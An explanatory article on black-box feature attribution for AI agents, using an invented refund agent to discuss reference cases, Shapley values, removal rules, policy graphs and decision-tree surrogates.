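# Explaining an agent's decisions from its input features alone: black-box feature attribution

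## Agents, decisions and feature attribution

Feature attribution explains what a machine-learning system did by giving each input a score for how much it moved the output. A bank might use it to see which entries on a loan application raised a risk estimate, and an engineer might use it to see which sensor readings led a controller to open a valve. Researchers first developed most of these methods for models that predict or classify, and later applied them to agents. Some methods require access to the system's internal workings, but black-box methods need only its inputs and choices, which are often all that anyone outside the developer can get.

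An agent is a system that observes a situation, chooses an action, and may then face a new situation that its action helped to produce. Unlike a classifier that labels photographs, an agent that turns down a customer may then have to handle the customer's reply. Some agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward for good results. Others run on a language model, which a developer supplies with instructions and tools, such as one for issuing payments.

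An agent has a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes deterministic policies, which assign one action to each situation, from stochastic policies, which assign a probability to every available action. The usual notation is π(a|x), the probability that the agent takes action *a* when it observes *x*. This notation also covers deterministic policies, for which every probability is 0 or 1.

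The *x* usually has parts, called features. Each feature is a named quantity that can take different values, such as the speed of a vehicle or the age of an account. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) explains reinforcement-learning agents using such features. For instance, it examines how an agent's horizontal position affects the probability that it moves in a certain direction. The features are less obvious for a language-model agent. It may read a customer's email, and somebody has to decide that "the parcel was late" should count as a feature.

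### A refund agent

Refunds are a realistic job for an agent. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's competition and consumer regulator, includes a worked example of an agent that processes refund requests. The Australian retailer Kogan uses an agent built with the software company Salesforce to examine customers' photographs of damaged goods in returns cases, according to iTnews' *Kogan taps AI agent to handle customer service*.

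Take a much simpler, invented agent. It sees three features of each request: whether the parcel was late, whether the customer is loyal or new, and the tone of the message. It either grants the refund or refuses it, with these probabilities:

| Parcel | Customer | Probability of granting the refund |
|---|---|---|
| On time | New | 0.1 |
| Late | New | 0.3 |
| On time | Loyal | 0.3 |
| Late | Loyal | 0.9 |

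Tone has no effect. A polite customer and a furious one have the same chance if the other two facts match.

The decision to explain is granting a refund to a loyal customer whose parcel was late, which the agent does with probability π(grant | late, loyal) = 0.9. In this example, removing a feature means switching it to its other value, so late becomes on time and loyal becomes new. Real features seldom have exactly one other value, so choosing a replacement is harder.

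The delay adds 0.2 to the probability if the customer is new and 0.6 if the customer is loyal, so how much the delay mattered depends on whether loyalty is counted first. Likewise, how much loyalty mattered depends on whether the delay is counted first. The four probabilities do not determine which feature should get credit for the extra 0.4 that appears only when both are present.

### What a score measures

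An attribution score is one method's answer to that question. A positive score means that the feature pushed the probability of the chosen action up, and a negative score means that it pushed the probability down. In many methods the scores are additive, meaning that they sum to the gap between the probability in the actual case, *x*, and the probability in some other case that serves as the point of comparison, *x′*:

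π(a|x) − π(a|x′) = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here φ₁ is the score of the first feature, φ₂ that of the second, and so on up to φₙ. If the comparison is a new customer whose parcel came on time, the scores for the refund must add up to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The equation doesn't determine how that total is divided among the features.

The left-hand side contains probabilities, so for a stochastic policy, attribution can explain how likely an action was but not why the agent happened to sample it. For example, the agent gives a loyal customer with a late parcel a refund with probability 0.9, so it refuses about one such customer in ten. No feature explains why it refused that customer and refunded the others, because it received the same features for all of them.

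The action is also distinct from its consequences. Beechey and his co-authors illustrate this with a self-driving car that follows road signs to its destination. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right, but a left turn would have led to the destination by a route of equal length. The direction on the sign therefore influences which way the car turns but not how far it travels, so an explanation of the behaviour would be wrong as an explanation of the outcome. Similarly, in the shop, the features behind a refund may not be the ones that determine whether the customer comes back.

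### One decision or the general tendency

A local explanation concerns one decision, such as a refund to one customer. A global explanation concerns the whole policy, for example how far late delivery tends to influence refunds across all the shop's customers. According to *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018), a local explanation helps a user decide whether to trust a prediction, and a global one helps them decide whether to trust the model.

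Averaging local explanations is one common way to produce a global one. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) applies both kinds to a single agent that controls an industrial compressed air system. Scores averaged over many inputs identify the features that matter consistently, such as pressure. Charts of the scores for a single decision help with debugging and checking odd cases. A plot of each feature's score against its raw value falls between the local and global explanations, and can show whether the controller has learned a physically plausible response.

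Permutation importance measures how much an agent's decisions depend on a feature without using individual scores. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) uses it, among other measures, to examine an agent that recommends treatment for sepsis. The analyst shuffles one feature's values across many recorded observations, leaves the other features unchanged, runs the policy again and measures how much its choices change. A large change means that the decisions depend strongly on that feature.

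The local and global answers can differ and both be correct. If only one parcel in a hundred arrives late, lateness has little to do with the shop's refunds in general, even though it made the difference between 0.3 and 0.9 for the customer in the example. If a strike delays half the parcels, lateness ranks high in the global answer, although the policy is the same. A global figure therefore describes the policy together with the mix of cases it is applied to, so one calculated from last year's records may not suit this year's customers.

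### The reference case

Every score depends on a reference case, which the method compares with the actual one. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, find that every additive method needs a reference case, whether or not its users state it. Common choices are an input of all zeros, the population average, a sample of real cases, or an input made for the purpose, such as a blurred copy of an image.

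For the refund, a natural reference is the new customer whose parcel arrived on time, but a new customer whose parcel was also late is equally valid. With the second reference, the gap to explain shrinks from 0.8 to 0.6, and the delay is no longer part of the explanation because both parcels were late. The first reference suits someone who wonders why this customer got a refund when most buyers with no complaint about delivery do not, while the second suits the new customer who waited just as long and did not get a refund.

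Ordinary explanations have the same structure. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in separating the fact, which is what happened, from the contrast case, which is what someone expected instead. People tend to ask why when something surprises them. The contrast case also makes explaining easier, because only the causes that differ between the two cases matter. If somebody asks why a program labelled a picture as some other bird rather than a magpie, it doesn't help to mention the beak, feathers, wings and feet, because magpies have those too.

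Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference deliberately. If grading software gives an essay a B+, they suggest comparing it only with essays that got an A−, the next grade up. They also measured how much the choice can matter, using a lending model that predicted whether borrowers would default. The model gave a high-income applicant a score of 0.28, high enough for a rejection. Compared with all applications, whose average score was 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts received 0.10 of the difference, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received 0.00. Compared with accepted applications only, whose average was 0.05, recent accounts still came first with 0.11, but the other three received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. An applicant who saw only the first set of figures would have concluded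 that credit score and income had nothing to do with the rejection.

The reference is easiest to overlook when it is an average. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) examines scores based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. In their common form, these scores explain the difference between the output and the average output, but there may be no situation in which the system produces that average. If the four kinds of request were equally common, the refund agent's average probability of granting a refund would be 0.4, but no customer ever faces that probability. Dividing the difference between 0.9 and 0.4 among the features is legitimate, but it doesn't compare the customer with any particular other customer.

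An average over many references can also hide disagreement among them. Merrick and Taly explained a bicycle-hire model's prediction of 210 rentals in one hour by comparing that hour with many others, one at a time. The hour of day had a mean score of only about 3 rentals because its positive and negative scores cancelled, yet it had the largest score of any feature in more than 60% of the comparisons.

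A rule that treats two facts alike can still give them very different scores. Merrick and Taly built a toy model that recommends hiring a furniture mover only if the applicant is both male and a good lifter. As with the refund agent, neither fact is enough on its own. For a man who lifts well, one existing method gave each fact 0.375, while another gave 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting. The first method drew its references evenly from all possible applicants. The second drew them from the actual pool, which was 90% male, so being male hardly set this applicant apart. The second set of scores would reassure someone checking for sex discrimination, even though the rule never hires women.

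The problem also arises outside hiring and lending. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tests attribution on Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations first used as a simplified model of atmospheric convection. Moving the reference from the system's long-run average to a state at its far edge changed the scores markedly, even though the method's mathematics stayed the same. According to the study, a variable may look important simply because its value is far from the chosen reference.

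This lets whoever picks the reference influence the result. A shop that wants to avoid discussing how it treats new customers could compare the refund only with decisions about other loyal customers. Loyalty would then disappear from the explanation without anyone lying. Stating the reference beside the scores lets a reader notice this but does not prevent it.

### Who asks, and what they can see

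Developers ask for explanations because something went wrong. *STACHE* (2025), a method for explaining single decisions of reinforcement-learning agents, uses the example of a taxi agent that generally drives well but then turns into a wall. A developer wants to know which features of that moment the agent was sensitive to. A table of scores may serve a developer well, but Du and his co-authors warn that a full list of feature importances will overwhelm a lay user, who usually wants the main reason or two.

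Auditors and businesses that use agents ask why an agent made a decision because they have to answer for the results. The CMA explains that under UK consumer law, a business is responsible for what its agent does even if another company designed it. Its guidance recommends that an experienced person regularly check whether refund decisions reflect the nature of the customer's request. That person would want to confirm, among other things, that the tone of the request has no effect on the decision.

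People affected by a decision may also need an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had denied a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice held that European data-protection law gives her a right to an explanation of how the system used her data, so that she can contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computational step would satisfy that right. The court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Switching "late" to "on time" is a similar approach. The right applies to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which may or may not include a refused refund.

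Few of these people can look inside the agent. The credit-assessment company in the Austrian case pleaded trade secrecy. The court ruled that this could not justify a blanket refusal, but it allowed for a regulator or judge to examine the material and decide how much of it the customer may see. Even the business that runs a commercial agent often cannot look inside it. Nearly all the agents in the *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of thirty prominent ones, depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Of the thirty, 23 are fully closed-source as products, and for 23 there is no information about third-party testing. A shop that builds its refund agent on such a model can write the instructions, log each request and decision, and perhaps rerun an old request with one detail changed, but it cannot inspect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that produce the decision.

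## What a method needs when it sees only features and decisions

Black-box attribution methods treat the agent as a function that takes in features and outputs a probability. They need very little from the agent, but the analyst has to supply a good deal.

### The formal requirement

Call the decision feature space Z. It contains every combination of feature values that the analyst wants to consider. For the refund agent it has eight members, because delivery, loyalty and tone each take two values. A member *z*, such as (late, loyal, polite), is the analyst's description of a request. The agent itself receives something else, perhaps an order record and an email, so the analyst also needs a map *h* from feature values to what the agent observes. The quantity to explain is

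g(z) = π(a|h(z))

which is the probability of action *a* when the agent observes a case with features *z*.

The method uses no other information about the agent, so a neural network, a table of rules and a human clerk would all get the same scores if they granted each of the eight kinds of request with the same probability. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know the architecture or the weights. The function *g* doesn't have to be differentiable, meaning that it has a well-defined slope, either. This helps because loyalty is a yes-or-no feature, and an agent that passes a language model's output through ordinary if-then code may have no useful slope.

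In reinforcement learning, *h* is often trivial. Beechey and colleagues, for example, assume that a state is a list of feature values, such as the two coordinates of an agent's location. For a language-model agent, somebody has to write a sentence that expresses "late", and "my parcel came four days late" may produce a different probability from "delivery was a bit slow". The analyst can fix one wording, but then the scores apply only to that wording. Averaging over many wordings takes more runs but comes closer to measuring the effect of lateness itself.

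A method that works from logs must map what the agent observed to features. This is easy when the feature is "late" and the log includes a delivery record, but telling from an email that a customer is "furious" takes judgement, and any mistakes carry over into the explanation.

### What the analyst has to supply

The analyst needs a definition of the decision as well as the feature list and a way to set or observe the features. The invented agent only grants or refuses, but a real one might offer half the money, ask for a photograph or pass the case to a colleague. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) proposes that the outcome be determined by a recorded rule that does not call a model. If a language model judged whether an email amounted to a refusal, variability in its judgments would be mixed with the effect under study. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and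 colleagues, 2026) adds that feature scores for one step of an agent's work are informative only alongside the actions the agent could have taken and the state that conditioned its choice, including its memory.

Memory is hard to handle because *g* has only one argument. Suppose the agent has a note that this customer has already had two refunds this month. Switching "late" to "on time" isolates the effect of the delay only if the note is the same in both runs. The test runs can also change the agent's notes. After a hundred trial requests in one customer's name, the agent may treat the account as fraudulent, so the analyst has to restore the memory before each run.

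The same goes for anything the agent looks up. Mahale's specification for agent records includes any external data a tool read and when it was read, since a change in the database could also change the decision in a rerun. It also requires each tool's side effects to be declared. A replay should block any tool with irreversible effects and record that it did so, because otherwise the shop might pay out a refund every time it tested an explanation.

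Randomness can remain even when the analyst tries to switch it off. Language models have a setting called temperature, and at zero they should always choose the most likely next token, or piece of text. Mahale reports a measurement by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts, which first diverged at the 103rd token. They diverged because the server's arithmetic varied slightly with the number of requests it was handling at once. With software that removed this dependence, all 1,000 texts were identical. If a decision changes after the analyst changes a feature, the feature may therefore not be the cause, even at temperature zero. The analyst should first rerun the unchanged case to see how much the decision varies.

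Setting the temperature to zero may also change the policy under study. If the refund agent always took its more likely action, it would grant every request from a loyal customer with a late parcel and refuse all others. The effect of the delay would fall from 0.2 to 0 for new customers and rise from 0.6 to 1 for loyal ones.

### Levels of access

| What the analyst can get | What becomes possible |
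|---|---|
| Logged decisions | Counting which actions went with which features; fitting choice models or surrogate models |
| One sampled action per query | Choosing the cases; changing one feature at a time; estimating *g* by repetition |
| Action probabilities | Reading *g* directly |
| Gradients | Computing the output's sensitivity to every input at once |
| Internal activations | Searching for information inside the agent before it acts |

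A log of past decisions covers only the cases that happened to arise. If no loyal customer complained about a parcel that came on time, the log contains nothing about that combination. The features in a log are also correlated. If loyal customers tend to place cheaper orders and the agent is more generous with cheap orders, a simple count will attribute some of the effect of price to loyalty.

Several rules may also fit the same log of features and decisions. *Pando* (2026) compares interpretability methods on models that make decisions such as whether to buy a car. One of these methods samples many candidate decision trees, keeps those that agree with the observed decisions, and predicts new decisions by majority vote among them.

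Whoever runs the system usually determines whether the log records the right features. Mahale finds that the EU's AI Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so it sets no such minimum for credit-scoring systems. The duty to keep logs applies to credit-scoring systems only from December 2027. Logs must be kept for at least six months, compared with ten years for the technical documentation.

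**Sampled actions.** The analyst can use queries to create the missing cases and hold the price fixed. But if each query returns a single action, the analyst has to repeat the query and count the grants. The share of grants in *n* independent runs has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of √(p(1−p)/n), where *p* is the true probability of a grant. For *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 100, this is 0.03.

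Scores are built from differences between estimated probabilities, so the errors in those estimates accumulate. With 100 runs per case, the effect of the delay on a loyal customer is 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.055. The extra 0.4 that appears only when both features are present depends on all four probabilities, so its standard error is larger, about 0.077. Even if tone has no effect on loyal customers with late parcels, an auditor would typically see a difference of about 0.04 between polite and furious ones by chance. Halving any of these errors takes four times as many runs.

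If the agent reports its action probabilities, eight queries are enough to learn *g* for the whole feature space. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about testing language models. Log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to its tokens) let evaluators estimate performance directly instead of sampling. The paper classes this as grey-box access, between black-box and white-box. One reason for developers to be cautious is that outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture.

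When an agent reasons in writing before it acts, the probability of the final word "grant" depends on that reasoning, which may differ from run to run. Even with access to token probabilities, the analyst has to sample several chains of reasoning and average over them to estimate π(a|x).

Gradient and activation methods both require access to the model's internals. Gradient methods score the pieces of input that the model processes, so the analyst may have to convert those scores into scores for features. *Pando*, for example, adds up the scores of all the tokens in a field to score that field. Activations can provide information before the agent makes a decision. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) trains probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to detect just before each step whether the agent should use a tool.

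These levels of access only partly build on one another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats black-, grey- and white-box access as cumulative but puts logs in a separate category, along with training data and source code. An outside researcher may be able to query a model as often as they like without seeing any record of its real decisions, while a regulator may hold the records but be unable to run the agent. According to the same work, outside access to frontier systems is still at the developer's discretion.

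### Model-agnostic, perturbation-based and post hoc

"Model-agnostic," "perturbation-based" and "post hoc" describe a method's access, procedure and timing, respectively, though people often use them interchangeably. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs. A perturbation-based method works by changing an input and seeing what happens. A post hoc explanation comes after the developer has built the agent.

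Counting decisions in a log is model-agnostic but involves no perturbation. Switching "late" to "on time" and measuring the change in the agent's activations is perturbation-based but not model-agnostic. A gradient-based saliency map of a trained network is post hoc but neither model-agnostic nor perturbation-based. You may not be able to tell from a method's name which of these properties it has. Chaduvula and colleagues point out that SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values, has both model-agnostic versions and versions that rely on a model's internals.

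It can also be unclear whether a method is intrinsic or post hoc. Du and colleagues place decision trees that imitate a complex model under intrinsic interpretability, because the result is a transparent model that performs about as well. Other researchers call the same kind of tree post hoc. A tree that replaces the original agent explains its own decisions exactly, but if the original agent stays in use, the tree is a surrogate and may be wrong about the agent's decisions.

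### Policy graphs

A policy graph is a surrogate that an analyst can build from recorded behaviour alone. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, start by recording what an agent observes and does. A discretiser, a set of rules chosen by the analyst, converts each observation into a short list of facts, and each distinct list becomes a node. Each arrow is labelled with the probability P(s′, a|s), estimated as the share of visits to state *s* in which the agent took action *a* and then arrived in *s′*. If a log has 200 requests from loyal customers with late parcels and the agent granted 180, the "grant" arrows leaving that node add up to 0.9. The graph also shows what tended to happen next, such as the customer's reply.

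The analyst then adds hypotheses about what the agent is working towards, which the paper calls desires. A desire *d* consists of a set of states and an action *a_d* that would fulfil it there. In a cooking game, this might be to hand over the soup while standing at the serving counter. The intention I_d(s) is the probability, according to the graph, that an agent now in state *s* will go on to fulfil the desire:

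I_d(s) = Σ P(p) · P(a_d | last state of p)

The sum runs over every path *p* from *s* to a state where the agent can fulfil the desire, excluding paths on which the agent fulfils it earlier. Despite terms like "desire" and "intention", these quantities are only probabilities of reaching certain outcomes. The analyst attributes an intention to the agent when the probability passes a threshold, which was 0.5 in the main experiments.

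Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two agents share a kitchen and deliver onion soup, after observing 1,500 episodes. In one test, the graph played in the agent's place. In one kitchen layout, the original pair scored about 108 points on average, while a copy based on what the agent was holding, the state of the pots and the way to each object scored zero. They then changed only the feature list. Adding what the partner was holding didn't help, but adding where the partner stood raised the copy's score to the original's level.

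Summary statistics don't always reveal a bad feature list. In the paper's invented example, an agent at a traffic light earns a reward only for moving up on green. Green is rare, so a list that merges green with yellow can hide the rewarded decision and still leave less average uncertainty about the agent's next action than a list that singles out green.

The results for intentions were uneven. In the best case, the graph attributed an intention to an agent 77% of the time, and the expected fulfilment rate was 91%. For agents that specialised in delivering soup in another layout, it attributed one only about 15% of the time. An agent that acted at random also had a high fulfilment rate, but only in states where it spent less than 0.1% of its time. A high fulfilment rate therefore means little unless we also know how often the graph attributes an intention.

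In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 830 recorded drives of about twenty seconds each, without access to the system that controlled the car. They described each moment with eleven features, such as speed, position in the lane and whether a pedestrian was in front. Using the graph, they could attribute some intention to the car 75.7% of the time, with a fulfilment rate of 92.0%.

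The method's failures show that it depends heavily on the analyst's inputs. The data did not include the colour of traffic lights, so the researchers assumed that every light was red. The car did not slow down in 16.4% of the cases where the graph predicted that it would, probably because the light was green. In another scene, the graph registered a lane change too late because the map lacked part of a lane divider.

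The most instructive error occurred when another vehicle cut in and the car braked. The method attributed the braking to an intention to change lanes to the left, based on an expected increase of 0.008 in that intention. The list of desires did not include avoiding a collision. An analyst who had not watched the scene might have accepted the explanation.

Policy graphs also cannot properly answer counterfactual questions. If the agent never took an action in some state, the graph has no data on what would have followed, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that answering would take a causal model. The graphs therefore describe only how an agent behaves in the situations it meets, while an attribution score that compares the actual case with one that never occurred is meant to tell us more.

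### Decision trees put into words

A decision tree predicts an action through a series of simple tests, such as whether the parcel was late and then whether the customer is loyal. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) train a tree to imitate an agent. To explain one decision, they use a template to convert the path of tests that leads to it into text. They give this text to a language model, along with a description of the environment and a few examples, and the model writes the explanation.

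The paper describes the method as relying only on observed states and actions, but a log of these is not enough for its training algorithm, DAgger, which must also be able to query the agent. DAgger lets the unfinished tree act, collects the situations it reaches, queries the original agent for its action in each, and trains the tree again. This prevents small errors from leading the tree into situations it has never seen.

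A path through a decision tree names the features used in a prediction but doesn't score them, and it can hide weaker effects. For example, a tree for the refund agent's more likely action would predict a refund if the parcel was late and the customer loyal, and a refusal otherwise. These predictions are right in all four cases, but they don't show that a delay raises a new customer's chance of a refund from 0.1 to 0.3.

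For most of the tests, Zhang and colleagues used agents with hand-written rules, so they knew the true reason for each action. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, some agents explored every room before doing anything else, while others cleared rubble and rescued victims as they found them. The hardest cases were moves that fitted both strategies. When the agent was exploring, explanations based on the tree identified its strategy in 90% of these cases. Explanations based on raw samples of its behaviour, or on no behavioural data, never did. Without the tree, the language model defaulted to the explanation that an agent in a rescue task is rescuing people. Each figure comes from only 20 cases, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

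But in the same ambiguous cases, the exploring agent's exact destination was identified from the tree-based explanations only 35% of the time. When a rescuing agent was about to complete its current goal, the language model predicted the next move correctly in 40% of cases using these explanations, compared with 75% using raw samples. The path through the tree contains only the tests relevant to the current action, so it is little help in predicting what the agent will do next.

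The researchers also had 29 people predict an agent's next move. Participants did significantly better with the tree-based explanations than with no explanation, explanations based on raw samples, or the bare text of the path. They did not do significantly better or worse with explanations by a human expert, although a study this small could easily miss a difference.

Participants did not significantly prefer the tree-based explanations to those based on raw samples, even though the raw-sample explanations were much less useful for prediction. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation did not match the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of a different agent. Participants also could not reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts. A shop that chose an explanation method by asking customers which one they found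 most helpful could easily end up with one that misdescribes its agent.

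## How a feature is removed from a decision

To score a feature, a method compares what the agent does with and without that feature. But a policy gives action probabilities only for complete observations. The refund agent has one probability of granting a refund when the parcel was late and another when it came on time, but none when the delivery date is unknown. Beechey and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement-learning policies.

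Every method therefore has to add a removal rule, which determines what the agent is shown when a feature counts as absent. The rule extends the policy to a function v(S), the coalition value, which is the probability of the chosen action when only the features in the set S are present. When S contains every feature, v(S) is the policy's own probability. For smaller sets, it depends partly on the rule. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing explanation methods work by simulating removal, using 14 different rules.

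Covert and his co-authors also require that v(S) not depend on the values of the removed features. Switching a feature to its other value, as in the refund example, breaks this requirement because the replacement reveals the original. If the replacement is "on time", the parcel must have been late. They raise the same objection to the version of LIME for tabular data. LIME fits a simple model around one decision, and this version replaces a value with any value except the original. In the refund example, always using "on time" as the replacement solves the problem. The scores for a late parcel stay the same, but a parcel that came on time now gets a delivery score of zero instead of a negative score.

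### Placeholders and deleted text

The rule that needs the least computation replaces the missing feature with a fixed value, such as zero, an average or a special marker. The agent may treat this placeholder as a fact. For example, if a parcel's unknown delay is replaced with zero days, the agent may act as if the parcel arrived on time. Beechey and colleagues point out that a marker for "unknown" helps only if the agent learned in training what the marker means.

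Placeholders can also push all of a model's decisions in one direction. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, call this missingness bias. In their example, a classifier detects a tumour in a brain scan, but changes its answer to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of the image outside the tumour. They measure the bias by hiding features at random and checking how much the overall mix of predictions shifts. If blanking out random words made the refund agent refuse more often, almost every word in a successful request would appear to have helped the customer.

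Retraining the model on incomplete inputs can reduce the bias, but outsiders can't retrain a model they can access only through a developer's interface. Sridhar and colleagues instead apply a linear transformation to the model's raw class scores on a masked input. The transformation is fitted to predict the answer the model gave on the complete input. This reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables, and often worked as well as retraining. The method needs the raw scores, though, and the resulting attributions describe the model together with the correction.

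A common placeholder for a word in text is a mask token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses one, arguing that it cancels the word's meaning without making the input abnormal. That is only true if the model treats the token as a blank. The choice of filler can matter a lot. *OmniTrace* (2026) hid random passages from models that take both images and text. Replacing every token in a passage with the same average embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model) lowered log-probability by 1.70 nats per token, which is equivalent to dividing each token's probability by about 5.5. Blank tokens lowered it by only 0.03 nats. The drop with average embeddings was the same whichever passage was hidden, so the filler itself caused it. For video and audio, the two fillers gave similar results.

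Deleting the words avoids the need for a filler, but can leave a text that no longer makes sense. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) compares deletion with replacement as ways to take personal details out of prompts. Made-up values did more harm than deletion in some tasks, but replacement worked better when the user wanted structural guidance or empathy rather than precise facts. The study measured how useful the answers were, not how accurate attributions were, but an analyst studying the refund agent faces the same choice. If the analyst deletes "my parcel came four days late", the customer is asking for money without giving a reason. The agent may refuse only because the reason is missing, which doesn't tell us how it treats a customer whose parcel was on time.

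### Marginal and conditional draws

Instead of inventing a replacement, the analyst can take one from real cases. Let z_S be the values of the features that remain, and let *r* be a possible set of values for the removed ones. The marginal rule draws *r* according to how common it is overall:

v(S) = Σ p(r) · g(z_S, r)

The sum runs over every possible *r*, and *g* is the agent's probability of the chosen action. To remove loyalty and tone from a request, the analyst keeps "late", copies the loyalty and tone values from a randomly chosen past request, and queries the agent. The analyst repeats this for many random draws and averages the results. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that this gives the same Shapley values as computing scores against one reference case at a time and averaging them over many cases drawn from the data.

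The conditional rule draws *r* only from cases that share the remaining values:

v(S) = Σ p(r | z_S) · g(z_S, r)

The conditional rule differs from the marginal rule only in using p(r | z_S) instead of p(r), but this prevents some absurd inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data in which the marginal rule can combine "never married" with "husband". The conditional rule excludes this combination because nobody in the data has it.

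A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose an agent has two features, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal odds. The probability of the action is simply x₁, and the agent ignores x₂. In the data, however, x₂ matches x₁ nine times in ten. The decision to explain is the one at (1, 1), and the coalition values are:

| Features present | Marginal rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
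| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules give different results only when x₂ is the sole feature present. The marginal rule then draws x₁ without regard to x₂, so x₁ is 1 half the time. Under the conditional rule, x₁ has a 90% chance of being 1 because x₂ = 1.

A Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over every order in which features can be added, of which there are two here. Under the marginal rule, x₁ adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and x₂ adds nothing, so the scores are 0.5 and 0. Under the conditional rule, x₁ adds 0.5 if it comes first but only 0.1 after x₂, so its score is 0.3. Feature x₂ adds 0.4 if it comes first and nothing after x₁, so its score is 0.2. Both pairs of scores add up to 0.5, but the conditional rule assigns two-fifths of that total to x₂, which the agent never uses.

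To use the marginal rule, the analyst must be able to query the agent about combinations of features that may never have come up. The conditional rule requires only decisions on real cases, because v(S) is the average result among cases that share the features in S. In a log of refund requests, the value for "late" alone is the share of late-parcel requests that the agent granted. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), a method for analysts who can't query the model at all, can therefore explain only patterns in the data.

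When there are many features, few past cases match on all the remaining ones, so the analyst has to estimate the conditional distribution. One common approach is to assume that the features follow a joint bell curve. *RelShap* (2026) warns that such estimates can introduce false relationships between features. The marginal rule avoids this problem, but only because it ignores how the remaining features relate to the removed ones.

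### Retraining without the feature

An analyst could also train a new model without the feature, which avoids both missing values and impossible combinations of feature values. But each subset of features needs its own model, so three features require up to eight models and twenty require more than a million.

For agents, retraining without the feature has a more basic problem. Beechey and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning may not settle on a stable policy when the agent can't see everything relevant. Even if it does, the new agent has solved a different task. If the original agent learned badly, or didn't learn from rewards at all, we can infer little from a well-trained replacement about what the original would do with less information. For example, a refund agent trained without delivery records might learn to rely on the customer's tone. That would show that tone can substitute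 for the records, but not that the original agent pays attention to it.

### Fidelity to the agent or to the data

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes a causal argument for the marginal rule. It distinguishes a real-world feature from the value given to the program. The explanation concerns what the program does with its inputs, so the right test is to set one input and let the others vary as they normally do. Any link between the real-world features is irrelevant, because setting an input by hand breaks that link. In the paper's example, x₂ is a perfect copy of x₁ and the program uses only x₁, yet at (1, 1) the conditional rule gives each feature an attribution of 0.25.

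This criticism applied to the theory behind SHAP but not to most of its calculations. SHAP's inventors had proposed the conditional rule and used the marginal one as an easier approximation. Janzing and his co-authors concluded that the marginal rule was the correct one and that efforts to improve the approximation were a mistake.

Covert and colleagues defend the conditional rule by treating v(S) as a prediction made with partial information. Someone who knows only that x₂ = 1 and how the features are related should expect an output of 0.9. An answer of 0.5 would contradict the data. They argue that, given a data distribution, the conditional rule is the only one consistent with the standard axioms of probability. This argument is convincing for measuring how much information a feature carries about the decision. But Janzing and colleagues ask which inputs the program uses, and the axioms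 don't determine that.

The main objection to the marginal rule is that it tests the agent on inputs that could never occur. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) demonstrates the risk with a model that does not use one of its features. Changing the model's behaviour only where data is scarce distorted the marginal scores, even though the model behaved the same on typical cases. The paper proposes keeping the marginal approach but restricting it to plausible inputs, which made the scores more robust to such changes. Sridhar and colleagues note that a dishonest developer could exploit the marginal rule's weakness to hide a model's use of race or gender.

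How serious the objection is depends on the data. In the nine-in-ten example, x₁ and x₂ differ in one case out of ten, so the marginal rule tests the agent only on combinations it meets in real use. When x₂ is a perfect copy of x₁, as in Janzing's example, the two never differ. A reader who cares only about behaviour in real use could then reasonably ask what it means to say the agent follows x₁ rather than x₂.

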